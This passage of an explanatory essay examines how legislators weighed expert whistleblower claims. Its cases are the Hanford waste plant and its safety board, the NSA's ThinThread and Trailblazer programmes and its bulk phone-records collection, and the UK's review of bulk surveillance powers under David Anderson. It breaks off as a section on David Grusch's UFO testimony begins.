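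McCaskill began by saying that nobody in the room could reach a final conclusion about the science, and the rest of the Senate committee's record supports her. Senator Ron Johnson, who had heard alarming things at the round table about hydrogen explosions, asked the companies what the safety disagreement was about. Michael Graham of Bechtel replied that he was not "steeped in all the details", and James Taylor of URS had been in his job for eight weeks. Both said that the project was tracking the issues. The Board's staff had spent years on this question and the Board was available as a competent technical referee, but nobody from it testified. The senators put their technical questions to the companies instead.

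The senators did better with questions that required no engineering knowledge. McCaskill asked for a list of every concern the two engineers had raised and the current status of each. She also suggested that the department ask the engineers' replacements whether they shared those concerns. This is a good test for a layperson to propose because it gets a second expert opinion on the same facts, though a replacement who has seen two predecessors lose their jobs may not answer freely.

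Other questions were for the senators to decide, because they concerned contracting rules that Congress can change whether or not the mixers work. URS had fired Busche without the department's approval, although the contract listed her as key personnel. The companies said they did not need approval to dismiss someone for cause. McCaskill also objected that contractors had little reason to settle quickly, because the government could end up paying their legal costs if they settled without admitting wrongdoing.

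Congress also had to decide how much power the Board should have. Tamosaitis had asked Congress to make the Board's recommendations enforceable. McCaskill asked Matt Moury, a department official who had spent almost 20 years at the Board, why the Board couldn't provide third-party oversight of Hanford. He answered that the Board existed to help the department complete its mission, and that a separate role would undermine this purpose. The Board already oversaw Hanford but couldn't compel the department to act. With that power it could have stopped unsafe work, but it would also have become responsible for delays while old tanks leaked. Elected politicians have to choose between these risks, using what engineers can tell them about each.

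No court decided why Tamosaitis lost his post. In November 2014 an appeals court revived his lawsuit against URS, and in August 2015 the company's new owner, AECOM, settled for $4.1 million. The Los Angeles Times (2015) called this one of the largest known payments to a whistleblower in the Energy Department's cleanup programme. The settlement suggests that AECOM saw a real risk of losing at trial, but it is not evidence about whether the mixers would work.

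A year later Bechtel and URS agreed to pay $125 million over claims that they had charged the government for deficient materials and testing at the plant. The Justice Department's *United States Settles Lawsuit Against Energy Department Contractors for Knowingly Mischarging Costs* also alleges that Bechtel used federal contract money for a multi-year lobbying campaign. Tamosaitis had earlier testified that within weeks of his letter, Bechtel asked a senator's office for help responding to it. If both allegations are right, Congress was hearing the contractor's side at public expense, while Tamosaitis had to seek its attention on his own.

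### The plant and the Board in 2026

The Board closed its safety culture recommendation in July 2019 after concluding that the department had dealt with the underlying causes. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2019) reported that the department then planned to start treating high-level waste by 2036. The contested vessels have therefore never held the waste they were designed for. A separate part of the plant, for less radioactive waste, was in one of its final tests in September 2025, according to the Washington State Department of Ecology's *Cleanup Catchup* (2025). That part can take waste that crews treat beside the tanks, so it doesn't need the pretreatment building. In August 2026 crews finished emptying their 24th tank, leaving 153 to empty.

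The Board has had only one member, Patricia Lee, since October 2025 (Nuclear News, *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*, 2025). Without a quorum, it cannot issue formal recommendations. Administrations of both parties had left seats empty, according to *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), published by the campaign site nuclear-news.

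The Board is also losing access to information. In January 2026 it told Congress that the department was slow to answer but had not formally denied it any information (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026). But in the first half of the year the department refused eight requests, including some for safety information that the Board's staff had long been able to see, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). One refusal prevented a review of the testers that protect nuclear explosives from stray electricity at the Pantex weapons plant in Texas. Neugeboren (2026) reported from Nevada, in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, that the Board has also lost access to schedules of highly hazardous activities and to operational databases. The department argues that the Board lacks jurisdiction over some of what it asks for.

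Congress knows about the refusals because the Board must by law report them every six months. Congress can hold hearings on them, and the Senate can press the president for nominees. While the Board's seats remain empty, an engineer who writes to it as Tamosaitis did may get an investigation, but not a formal recommendation.

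## NSA surveillance programmes and the congressional intelligence committees, 2000 to 2015

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the US government, and almost everything about how it does so is secret. An NSA employee may go to prison for showing papers about this work to a journalist or a rival expert, as Tamosaitis and the General Electric engineers could do with theirs. In Congress, complaints about the agency's systems therefore go mainly to the House and Senate intelligence committees, which do most of their work in private.

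### ThinThread and Trailblazer

By the late 1990s the world's calls and emails were moving onto digital networks, and the NSA could collect far more than its analysts could read. A small team at the agency built a sorting system called ThinThread. William Binney, a mathematician, led the work with the computer scientist Ed Loomis and the analyst Kirk Wiebe. By their account, ThinThread examined traffic at the point of collection and used the pattern of who had contacted whom to select what to keep. It encrypted the identities of Americans, so analysts would need legal authority to see them.

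The agency's director, Michael Hayden, preferred a much larger project, Trailblazer, and signed its charter on 24 March 2000. Contractors would assemble it largely from commercial technology, and the first working version was due in the 2009 fiscal year. Binney's team warned that it would cost too much and arrive too late, when a cheaper system already worked.

Their ally in Congress was Diane Roark, a Republican on the staff of the House Intelligence Committee from 1985 until the early 2000s, who followed the NSA closely and helped ThinThread get money. She attracted an impressive amount of hostility from the intelligence agencies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Diane Roark and the Drama of Intelligence Oversight* (2011). The same writer's *Another Word on Diane Roark and Intelligence Oversight*, published by the Federation soon afterwards, added that the "intrusiveness"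 the NSA disliked was probably a virtue. Overseers of secret systems have to be intrusive, because nobody outside will ask the questions for them. But Roark was also backing one of two competing systems, so the committee could not rely on her to judge between them neutrally.

The committee ordered a study of Trailblazer from an outside technical body, the National Center for Applied Technology, whose reviewers interviewed the project's staff. In July 2001 they reported that the project was poorly executed and too expensive. They looked again that December and still found problems, despite some changes in management. Congress had independent technical support for part of the insiders' warning before anyone filed a formal complaint. It could have cut Trailblazer's budget, but the project continued.

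Hayden, who rejected ThinThread, later said that it could not handle the volume, variety and speed of modern communications. Intelligence lawyers feared that it would not work on a global scale and would sweep up too much American data, according to The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017). The objection about scale was serious and resembles the problem with the Hanford mixers, because a system that works at a pilot site may fail when the load is thousands of times larger.

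### What the inspector general upheld

In 2002 Binney, Wiebe, Loomis and Roark complained to the Defense Department's inspector general, who has authority over the NSA. Thomas Drake, a senior official still at the agency, became an important witness. The auditors worked from April 2003 to May 2004, with help from technical specialists in their own office. They sent their report, *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004), to the NSA and to the intelligence, armed services and defence spending committees. The public got a copy in 2011 with most of the findings blacked out.

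The complaint alleged that Trailblazer had wasted money, that the NSA had disregarded solutions to urgent national security needs, and that it had modified or suppressed studies. A fourth allegation is mostly illegible. The surviving text supports the second and third fairly well. When the NSA denied disregarding solutions, the auditors replied that its comments were inaccurate. When the NSA challenged the statement about studies, the auditors said they had supporting documents but had promised their sources anonymity. Many interviewees had asked for anonymity because they feared reprisals from management.

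The auditors told the NSA that the word "wasted" described the complaint and was not their conclusion. But the NSA's internal inspector general had found unjustified cost increases and excessive labour rates in a Trailblazer contract.

ThinThread had weaknesses of its own. A test team examined it in March 2002 and found no technical obstacle to what was presumably its deployment (the word is redacted). But it had no user manual, detailed schedule or agreed measure of success, and one part depended on a single person for maintenance. The testers thought several of these gaps posed a serious risk to deployment, though extra staff and better documentation could have fixed most of them. The unredacted text doesn't compare the two systems at full scale, the comparison a committee would most have needed.

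The Government Accountability Project, which represented Drake, Binney and Wiebe, argued in a Daily Kos post that the audit completely vindicated them. It quoted the auditors' warning that the NSA "may be developing" a less capable system that would take longer and cost significantly more. This is strong criticism of Trailblazer, but it is qualified by "may", and ThinThread had gaps. The audit vindicated their claims about the agency's conduct much more clearly than their claims about the engineering.

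The NSA answered that the world's most advanced cryptologic experts had assessed the situation and were confident in the agency's decisions. Outsiders could do little to check this, because both the systems and the experts' reasoning were secret. The schedule was easier to check. By February 2005 a panel chartered by the director was recommending a new baseline for Trailblazer, and a major decision had slipped from December 2004 to about September 2005. The complainants were right that the project was in serious trouble. Hayden told a Senate committee in 2005 that it was hundreds of millions of dollars over budget, and the agency abandoned it in 2006.

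One of their supporters, Eddington, the former CIA analyst who sued the Defense Department over the case, goes further and writes that ThinThread would probably have detected most or all of the 11 September hijackers if the agency had deployed it a few months earlier. No record can settle this, because investigators who search old data after an attack already know which names matter, while analysts in the summer of 2001 would have had to pick those names out from all the others.

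### What happened to the complainants

In July 2007 armed FBI agents searched the homes of Binney, Wiebe, Loomis and Roark on the same day. Agents searched Drake's home that November. The FBI was looking for whoever had told the New York Times about a secret surveillance programme. Agents may have suspected the four complainants because they had reason to know something about the programme, but the four believed the searches were retaliation for going to the inspector general. Prosecutors never charged any of the four.

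Drake had given information about the NSA's failings to a Baltimore Sun reporter. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, some of them under the Espionage Act, and he faced decades in prison. In June 2011, days before the trial, they dropped those charges and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour for exceeding his authorised use of a computer. John Crane, a former senior official in the inspector general's office, alleged in 2016 that colleagues there had passed information about the complainants to the Justice Department. If Crane is right, information from a confidential channel helped investigators identify the people who had used it.

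The searches and the prosecution probably affected what Congress heard afterwards, though they are not evidence of whether ThinThread was the better system. The auditors could get employees to talk only by hiding their names, and a committee that reads an anonymous statement cannot easily ask the employee who made it how she knows. Binney left the agency in 2001 and kept speaking publicly, including as a witness in London on bulk surveillance.

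### Briefings for a few leaders

In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect certain communications inside the United States without the court orders that a 1978 law required. The agency collected the contents of international calls and emails if it believed one party had links to al-Qaeda. It also collected records of calls and emails in bulk, including those of people under no suspicion.

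Roark learned of the programme through her contacts at the NSA. The chairman of her committee had attended White House briefings about it. Roark probably understood the agency's systems better than anyone else on the staff, but she had no authorised access to the programme. In *Diane Roark*, a 2013 Frontline interview, she called it "unethical, immoral, politically stupid, illegal and unconstitutional" and described her efforts to stop it.

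At first the White House told only the chair and the senior minority member of each intelligence committee about the programme. Later it sometimes included the party leaders of both chambers. Some committee staff held top-secret clearances, but a clearance gave them no right to learn about the programme.

Officials had a reasonable argument for keeping the group small. If al-Qaeda learned which communications the NSA could intercept, its members might switch to others, and each additional person who knew about the programme increased the risk of a leak. The law requires agencies to keep the intelligence committees informed with "due regard" for protecting sources and methods. On this view, the leaders could judge the programme on behalf of Congress and object if they disliked what they heard.

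The legal part of this argument was weak. The law expressly allows the president to limit notice of covert action, meaning secret operations to influence events abroad, to eight congressional leaders. It has no such provision for collecting intelligence, and in 2006 the Congressional Research Service concluded that the restricted briefings appeared inconsistent with the law. Despite the restrictions, the programme leaked to the New York Times, which revealed it in December 2005. The one source who later came forward, Thomas Tamm, was a Justice Department lawyer.

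### Senator Rockefeller's letter

Jay Rockefeller became the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2003. His staff said he heard nothing about the programme until 17 July (UPI, 2005). Hayden briefed him that day with George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, and Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, present. The two senators' counterparts from the House committee also attended.

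The same day, Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand because he could not give the text to a secretary. In the letter, quoted by Media Matters (2006), he said that the activities raised "profound oversight issues". He wrote that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney", and that since he could not consult staff or counsel he felt unable to fully evaluate the programme, "much less endorse" it. In another passage, quoted in NBC News' *A glimpse inside the supersecret world of intel*, he said he could not resolve his concerns without more information and independent legal or technical expertise. The secrecy rules also barred him from discussing the briefing with other senators on his committee, according to Talking Points Memo.

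Rockefeller said that he had no way to find out whether the programme was legal or useful, because he had only the word of the officials running it.

Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, after the programme became public. The Washington Times (2005) reported that Roberts was "puzzled" by the letter and scathingly disputed that Rockefeller had harboured such concerns. In his statement, printed in The American Spectator's *Roberts Rakes Rockefeller*, Roberts argued that senators have considerable power over the executive branch and that Rockefeller was pretending to be helpless. According to The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A ‘CYA’*, Cheney dismissed the letter as self-protection in a later television interview and said that nobody in the crucial meetings had objected.

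Roberts had a point that Rockefeller had the power to do more. Rockefeller could have pressed for a closed session of the committee or tried to block the agency's funding, and he seems to have done neither. He also risked little by writing a private letter. But this did not answer Rockefeller's complaint, because none of these powers would have let him determine whether the programme was lawful or worked. Cheney's claim that nobody objected is hard to reconcile with the letter, which Rockefeller wrote on the day of a briefing. Cheney also said that Rockefeller had to ask the vice president's office for a copy, which implies that the office had received it. Rockefeller said that nobody ever addressed his concerns. The journalist James Risen, whose book *State of War* EFF quotes, found no evidence of a reply.

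In 2009 the inspectors general of five agencies reported that the White House had relied on a single Justice Department lawyer for the first legal assessment. Other lawyers at the department gained access to the programme in 2003 and found that his opinions described parts of it inaccurately and had serious legal flaws. Their objections nearly led to mass resignations in March 2004. A senator's counsel might have noticed the same problems, but only if the White House had let counsel read the opinions. The inspectors general also found that most officials they interviewed struggled to name specific successes to which the programme had directly contributed.

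Publicity did not immediately give Congress better access. In June 2006 Arlen Specter, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote in an open letter to Vice President Cheney that the administration's position denigrated Congress's constitutional authority. He added that it was neither pleasant nor easy to say so to an administration of his own party.

### Snowden and the 54 plots

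By then the NSA had begun to move its bulk collection of telephone records to a new legal basis. From 2006 a secret court ordered telephone companies to hand over records of nearly all their customers' calls, under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a 2001 anti-terrorism law. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. An analyst could start with a number linked to terrorism, look up every number it had contacted, and repeat the step twice more. If each number had 75 new contacts, the third step alone would reach 75 × 75 × 75, or about 422,000 numbers.

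Some members of Congress knew about the NSA's bulk data collection but could not disclose it. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", then added that it did not do so wittingly. Wyden had classified information that contradicted this answer, but secrecy rules stopped him from correcting it at the hearing.

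Three months later Edward Snowden, a contractor's employee who had worked on NSA computer systems in Hawaii, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents. One was a court order requiring Verizon to supply its call records every day. Nobody needed technical expertise to judge this disclosure, because the order proved the factual claim and the government soon confirmed that it was genuine. Clapper apologised for his earlier answer, calling it "clearly erroneous".

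Debate then turned to whether the surveillance was useful. On 18 June the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing called *How Disclosed NSA Programs Protect Americans, and Why Disclosure Aids Our Adversaries*. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, testified that surveillance had helped prevent more than 50 potential terrorist events since 2001, and officials soon put the number at 54. On 24 July, during a House debate on an amendment to end the bulk collection, the committee's chairman, Mike Rogers, said the programmes had stopped terrorist attacks 54 times. The House rejected the amendment by 217 votes to 205.

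The 54 cases combined results from two programmes, one collecting telephone records and the other collecting the contents of communications of foreigners abroad under Section 702 of the foreign surveillance law. By the NSA's count, the Section 702 programme had contributed to 53 of the cases. Only 13 cases had any connection to the United States, and the telephone records had contributed to 12 of those. Twelve of the 54 cases concerned material support for terrorism, such as sending money, rather than plots.

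Patrick Leahy, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, undermined the claim with fairly simple questions. After reading the classified list of cases, he said at a hearing on 31 July that it did not show that the telephone records had helped to stop dozens of plots, or even several. He then asked John Inglis, the NSA's deputy director, how many cases would have turned out differently without the records. Inglis could offer one likely example. In October, Alexander agreed under questioning from Leahy that the 54 cases were not all plots and that only 13 had a connection to the United States.

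Leahy needed access to the list far more than a computer scientist's help. He had to distinguish "contributed to" from "would have failed without", then make a witness choose between the two claims. Wyden and fellow senator Mark Udall had already reached a similar conclusion through their access as Intelligence Committee members. In June they said they had seen no evidence that the bulk records had produced any uniquely valuable intelligence.

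### The Oversight Board reviews the cases

Thirteen senators also asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to investigate. The Board is an independent executive-branch agency whose five members and small staff can read classified files. According to Free Government Information, the senators wanted an unclassified report so that Congress and citizens could hold a "long overdue debate". This request avoided Rockefeller's difficulty because people with clearances would examine the evidence and then publish conclusions that any legislator could discuss with anyone.

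The Board took classified briefings, questioned the agencies and reviewed the 12 cases in which the telephone records had played a part. For each case, it considered what the records had added to what investigators already knew or could have obtained in other ways. In its report of 23 January 2014, the Board said it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It also knew of none in which the programme had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack.

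The telephone records had mostly supplied extra leads about suspects whom the FBI already knew, or shown that a foreign plot had no American connection. In seven years they had arguably identified one unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver whom a jury convicted of sending money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the Board thought that the FBI might well have found him without the programme. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of Moalin and his co-defendants. It added that the classified record did not support any impression, given by officials' public statements, that the telephone records were important to the case.

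The Board's majority concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. PogoWasRight's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board report says NSA bulk metadata collection* recorded that two of the five members dissented on legality. The dissenters, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, also thought the majority's test of value was too narrow, because investigators benefit from quickly ruling out an American connection and a tool that has not yet stopped an attack might stop the next one. Alexander and other officials made a similar case when they compared the records to an insurance policy.

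This is a fair objection to judging the programme only by its past successes. Seven years of cases cannot rule out that the records would matter in some future emergency. But the administration had defended the programme with a claim about the past, which the Board could check against the files. How much privacy to give up for an uncertain future benefit was then a political choice, which legislators are entitled to make.

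The Board's chairman, David Medine, presented the findings to the House Judiciary Committee within a fortnight, on 4 February (Medine 2014, *Statement of David Medine*). The Senate Judiciary Committee held its own hearing eight days later (*The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2014). In June 2015 Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records and left the records with the phone companies. The act also required the secret surveillance court, which until then had usually heard only from the government, to appoint a panel of outside advisers, who could include experts in communications technology.

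### The House committee's case against Snowden

The House Intelligence Committee approved a report on Snowden in September 2016, with support from both parties. The report concluded that he had done tremendous damage to national security and was not a whistleblower. By the committee's count, he had taken about 1.5 million documents, most of them about military and intelligence programmes unrelated to Americans' privacy. The committee found no evidence that he had tried to raise concerns with any oversight official, and said he could have come to the committee. It also called him a "serial exaggerator and fabricator" and described his quarrels with managers.

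Snowden says he raised concerns with colleagues and supervisors, but the NSA has released only one relevant email, in which he asked its lawyers which legal authorities take precedence. He has also said that Drake's treatment influenced his decision to go to the press. Agents had searched Drake's home after he cooperated with an official investigation, so Snowden had reason to fear similar treatment. As a contractor's employee, he also had weaker protection against retaliation than NSA staff, although the committee maintained that the law would have protected him.

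The committee's strongest criticism concerns the documents unrelated to domestic surveillance. The telephone records order could have started the public debate without them, though outsiders cannot measure the harm because the evidence for it remains classified. The complaint about official channels is less convincing coming from this committee, because its leaders already knew about the telephone records programme, had supported it, and had repeated the claim of 54 thwarted attacks to the House.

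## Bulk surveillance powers and the UK Parliament, 2015 to 2016

Snowden's documents also covered GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications and works closely with the NSA. In November 2015 the UK government published a draft Investigatory Powers Bill. It openly set out powers that, according to the government, its intelligence agencies already had under older and more obscure laws. Four of these were "bulk" powers, meaning that much of the data they obtain is about people who are not targets. Parliament had to decide whether to keep them. Before the bill became law, a team with security clearances examined the secret evidence and published its findings.

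Under bulk interception, GCHQ copies traffic, including the content of messages, from selected international links and searches it for foreign intelligence. Under bulk acquisition of communications data, phone and internet companies must hand over records of who contacted whom, when and from where, but not the content. Bulk equipment interference is large-scale hacking of devices and networks overseas. Bulk personal datasets are files on large numbers of people, such as the electoral register, most of whom are not suspected of anything.

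### Binney's evidence

A joint committee of seven peers and seven MPs examined the draft bill. Its staff included a policy analyst and a legal specialist, and it could appoint outside advisers. It had until 11 February 2016 to report. On 6 January it heard evidence from William Binney, the former NSA technical director who had led the work on ThinThread.

In the Joint Committee on the Draft Investigatory Powers Bill's *Oral evidence* (2016), Binney estimated that GCHQ wanted to collect 50 to 100 billion records a day, from which its analysts might produce one or two thousand analyses. He said that a keyword search of so much material returns so many matches that analysts miss threats, and people die. He wanted software to examine traffic as it passed and keep only what involved known targets, their close contacts or some other suspicious sign, such as a satellite phone in the mountains of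 Afghanistan.

Another witness, Ray Corrigan, made a mathematical version of this argument. Terrorists are so rare that even an accurate system will mostly flag innocent people. If a country of 65 million contains 3,000 terrorists and a program classifies 99 per cent of people correctly, it flags 2,970 terrorists and about 650,000 innocent people, so only one flagged person in 220 is a terrorist. This is a strong objection to any program that sorts a whole population with one test, but it is weaker against a search that combines several. If a second test is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, running it on the flagged people leaves about 2,940 terrorists and 6,500 innocent people. Real tests tend to share some of their mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

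David Wells, who had worked at GCHQ from 2005 to 2013, replied to Binney in writing. He compared bulk data to Google's search engine, which had become more accurate as it indexed more of the internet. An analyst with a precise question needs to look at only a small part of the data. The comparison works less well for an analyst looking for a plot that nobody has heard of.

Some of the committee's questions were about Binney himself. Victoria Atkins, a Conservative MP, established that he had left the NSA 15 years earlier and then helped run a consulting company. She asked whether he was saying that every serving officer who had told the committee they needed these powers was wrong. "I guess I am," he answered. A member of the committee later complained in The Register's *No, HMG, bulk data surveillance is NOT inevitable* (2016) of a "desperate attempt to shoot the messenger". His 15 years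 away from the NSA were a fair point to raise, because both the volume of data and the tools for searching it had changed, but the consulting company was much less relevant to whether GCHQ's analysts were overwhelmed.

Stuart McDonald of the Scottish National Party got further by asking about missing persons. Binney agreed that it would be useful for police to look up a missing person's internet records, which companies kept for up to six months. McDonald pointed out that this meant keeping everyone's records, since nobody knows in advance who will go missing. So Binney accepted some mass retention, provided that companies held the data and the police asked for particular records.

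Another member, Matt Warman, suggested that the bill's "request filter" already did what Binney wanted. But that filter was for searching records held by companies, and would not have reduced what GCHQ collected from cables. Binney and Warman misunderstood each other for several exchanges, and nobody in the room cleared up the confusion.

The Information Commissioner, Christopher Graham, who enforced data protection law, had told the committee the same afternoon that it had seen no real evidence of how useful the data was, only "the occasional anecdote". In its report, the Joint Committee on the Draft Investigatory Powers Bill (2016) acknowledged that, because of national security, it was "not well-placed to make a thorough assessment" of the bulk powers' value. It reasoned that the agencies would not ask for the powers unless they thought them useful. Their belief is weak evidence, since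 the NSA had also thought its telephone records programme useful. The committee's better idea was for the government to publish a fuller justification and let an independent body check the examples. It suggested that either the Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of parliamentarians who can see secret material, or the commissioner who oversaw interception do the checking.

### Anderson's team

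The government published a 47-page case for the bulk powers in March 2016. Labour, the main opposition party, pressed for an independent review, and the government chose David Anderson to lead it. Anderson was a barrister and the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, an official who reports on how anti-terrorism laws work. Keir Starmer, who spoke for Labour on the bill, told the Commons that the review team had to be able to judge whether other methods would have produced the same results.

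The home secretary announced the review on 7 June, when the bill was about to leave the Commons for the Lords. Anderson finished it on 7 August, before the Lords debated the bulk powers in detail in September. Most MPs had already voted on the bill without his findings, and could use them only when the bill came back with the Lords' amendments.

Anderson (2016), in *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*, explained that he needed people who already had high-level clearance, because getting it takes about six months, or four if officials hurry. He chose three:

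- Bob Nowill had been GCHQ's director of technology and engineering until 2005 and later worked on cyber security at BT.
- Gordon Meldrum had been director of intelligence at the National Crime Agency, where he used the agencies' reports in cases of organised crime.
- Cathryn McGahey, a barrister, had represented the interests of suspects in closed hearings, where her job was to attack the government's secret evidence.

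Nowill was included because a lawyer can ask an analyst whether another method would have worked but may not be able to tell whether the answer is right. Anderson thought nobody could have challenged GCHQ on technical grounds without detailed knowledge of its secret systems.

The team could see all the closed material that the agencies had given to the Intelligence and Security Committee and to the tribunal that hears complaints against the agencies, and it read a large quantity of it. It questioned some 85 intelligence officials and watched analysts at work. It also asked for internal papers on how useful the powers were, including any that hurt the agencies' case. The agencies called this request unprecedented but handed over many unredacted papers, some of which described failures. Such papers are better evidence than a submission to Parliament because they were not written to win a vote.

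### How the review tested the powers

The agencies supplied about 60 detailed case studies. The team read the original intelligence reports for many of them and questioned the people who had worked on those cases. Anderson required strict proof from the agencies, so he did not assume a power was useful just because an earlier review had said so.

Anderson asked whether the power had made a "significant contribution" to finding a threat, understanding it or acting on it. This standard is easier to meet than the one Senator Leahy had applied to the NSA, which was whether the case would have turned out differently. But Anderson also asked whether a less intrusive method could have achieved the same result.

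In one case, kidnappers had taken hostages in Afghanistan. GCHQ used bulk communications data to find them within 72 hours, then read messages showing that the hostages were in immediate danger, and soldiers rescued them. The team asked why GCHQ had not obtained a warrant for the particular phone or email address once it knew what to look for. GCHQ replied that this was not feasible in that location. Anderson concluded that without bulk interception one or more hostages would very probably have died before any rescue.

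Another case shows what the team's access added. The government published an account of how GCHQ had found a terrorist's contacts. Liberty, a civil liberties group, argued from this account that GCHQ could have started with a known suspect's data and followed his contacts outwards. But the secret file included a detail missing from the public version: the extremists were using several means of communication to hide their activities. Following contacts on one service would not have led to the unknown email address that mattered. Liberty's argument was sensible given what it knew, and only someone with the file could have answered it.

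Anderson found a proven operational case for bulk interception, bulk acquisition and bulk personal datasets. For bulk equipment interference he found a "distinct (though not yet proven)" case. The agencies had never used that power, so they could offer only hypothetical examples and results from narrower hacking operations. He thought other methods, where they existed, were often slower, riskier, more expensive or even more intrusive. He also expected encryption to make bulk interception gradually less valuable outside cyber defence.

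The verdict on bulk acquisition seemed to conflict with American experience. During the Commons debates, an MP had asked colleagues to leave Binney aside and consider two official American reviews that had found similar powers unnecessary (Parallel Parliament, *Investigatory Powers Bill (Tenth sitting) Debate*, 2016). One was the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's report on telephone records. Anderson accepted the Board's finding but argued that the British power could cover emails, texts and locations as well as calls, and that analysts could do more with the data than trace chains of contacts. The NSA had started searches from only about 300 numbers in 2012, whereas MI5, the domestic security service, made 20,042 applications to use its data in 2015. Anderson recognised that heavy use doesn't prove a power is useful, but he also had 25 case studies, some about active attack plans.

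The review had weaknesses. The agencies chose the case studies, and for four of the 13 on bulk interception, the team could neither question the staff involved nor see the documents. The agencies also made little attempt to measure how often bulk interception succeeded or failed. Anderson's impression was that they thought its value too obvious to need measuring. As a result, he could not give a success rate, though he could show that the powers had worked in particular cases and that just under half of GCHQ's intelligence reporting drew on bulk interception. He did not assess whether the money would have done more good elsewhere, for instance in hiring police.

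Anderson also had no mandate to say whether the powers were proportionate or had adequate safeguards, because his terms of reference left those questions to Parliament.

### The answer to Binney

Binney corresponded with the review, and the team put his criticisms to GCHQ. Part of the answer concerned how bulk interception works. GCHQ taps only a tiny fraction of the roughly 100,000 links that made up the global internet. Filters discard much of the traffic on those links almost immediately. One system then compares the rest with a list of known phone numbers and email addresses and keeps only the matches. Another works on far fewer links and holds filtered data long enough to run searches that combine several criteria.

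The first system is close to what Binney recommended. It needs a bulk warrant because computers must briefly hold a copy of everything on the link to check it, so his design would probably have needed one too. The disagreement was about keeping data on people who were not yet suspects. David Pepper, a former director of GCHQ, told MPs in April 2016 that if the agency collected only on known targets, it could not work backwards from a new threat to find who else was involved. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences had concluded in 2015 that nothing could completely replace bulk collection as a record of the past.

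Anderson wrote that the risk of drowning in data was undeniable and that Binney was "plainly correct" about the need to cut the volume as early as possible. But the team saw no sign that GCHQ's analysts were failing because they had too much data, or that contractors had pushed the agency into collecting too much, as Binney said they had at the NSA. Because the team had seen the system, its direct answer to Binney is more persuasive than anything the Joint Committee could have produced, but it still rests on briefings, internal papers and what GCHQ staff said. The team did not run Binney's method and GCHQ's on the same data to see which found more.

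### Was the team too close to the agencies?

Critics of the review thought its team was too close to the agencies. Nowill had been a senior official at GCHQ, and Meldrum had depended on the agencies' intelligence. Anderson had written in 2015 that bulk interception was valuable, so he was partly reviewing his own opinion.

Anderson replied that he was "not too proud to change my mind". He praised Nowill's independence and pointed out that knowledge of GCHQ's systems is rare. He had also consulted privacy groups, academics and former intelligence staff, and all three members of his team endorsed the conclusions. Big Brother Watch's *David Anderson publishes his Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016) called the review the most detailed examination of the powers, although the group had argued against them.

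The need for existing clearance is a good explanation of whom Anderson could recruit in June, but the government was partly responsible for that constraint. The Joint Committee had asked for an independent assessment in February. If officials had started then, they could probably have cleared an academic with no history at GCHQ in time to join the team.

### The Technology Advisory Panel

Anderson's one recommendation was a standing panel of independent academics and industry experts to advise on how technology was changing and how the agencies could intrude less on privacy. Parliament kept all four bulk powers and wrote the panel into the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees the use of surveillance powers, appoints the panel's members. The panel advises the Commissioner, the judges who approve warrants and, on request, ministers.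 The panel's advice cannot bind the judges, according to *Technology Advisory Panel*, a page from the Commissioner's office.

The panel therefore helps Parliament only indirectly. A committee that hears from another witness like Binney cannot ask the panel for an opinion on the evidence, but it can read the panel's annual report, which the prime minister lays before both Houses along with the Commissioner's report. Starmer (2025), by then prime minister, laid both reports in December 2025.

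The panel has done a good deal with few resources, which Silverman, its first chair, put at about one person-year in total. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* records advice on encryption, drones and machine learning. Members also joined inspections and gave "crucial support" to an investigation of a serious compliance failure with implications for national security. Later the panel wrote papers on what makes surveillance more or less intrusive and how to measure intrusiveness. It has also published a framework for judging whether a particular AI model is a proportionate tool for an investigation, according to IPCO (2025).

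By August 2025 the Technology Advisory Panel had six members, and Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* (2025) described them as a mixture of academics, former spies and technical experts. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner has since reappointed the panel's chair, the computer scientist Muffy Calder, for two years from January 2026 (IPCO, 2026).

Technical advice is of limited use if an agency gives its overseers false information. Computer Weekly recounts a June 2025 BBC report that MI5 had given its overseers false information about its handling of a violent neo-Nazi agent. The Commissioner's office had amended a draft report because of MI5's assurances, and told the BBC that it had been "misled". Anderson's team had partly protected itself against being misled by reading original documents and questioning the analysts who wrote them.

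## David Grusch's claims of hidden UFO programmes, 2023 onwards

Tamosaitis, Binney and the General Electric engineers were all right about something important, even where they overstated their case. Official investigators rejected David Grusch's central claim altogether. On 26 July 2023 Grusch, a former intelligence officer, told a House Oversight subcommittee under oath that the US government had a secret, decades-old programme to retrieve crashed craft of "non-human" origin and copy their technology. He said officials had hidden it from Congress.

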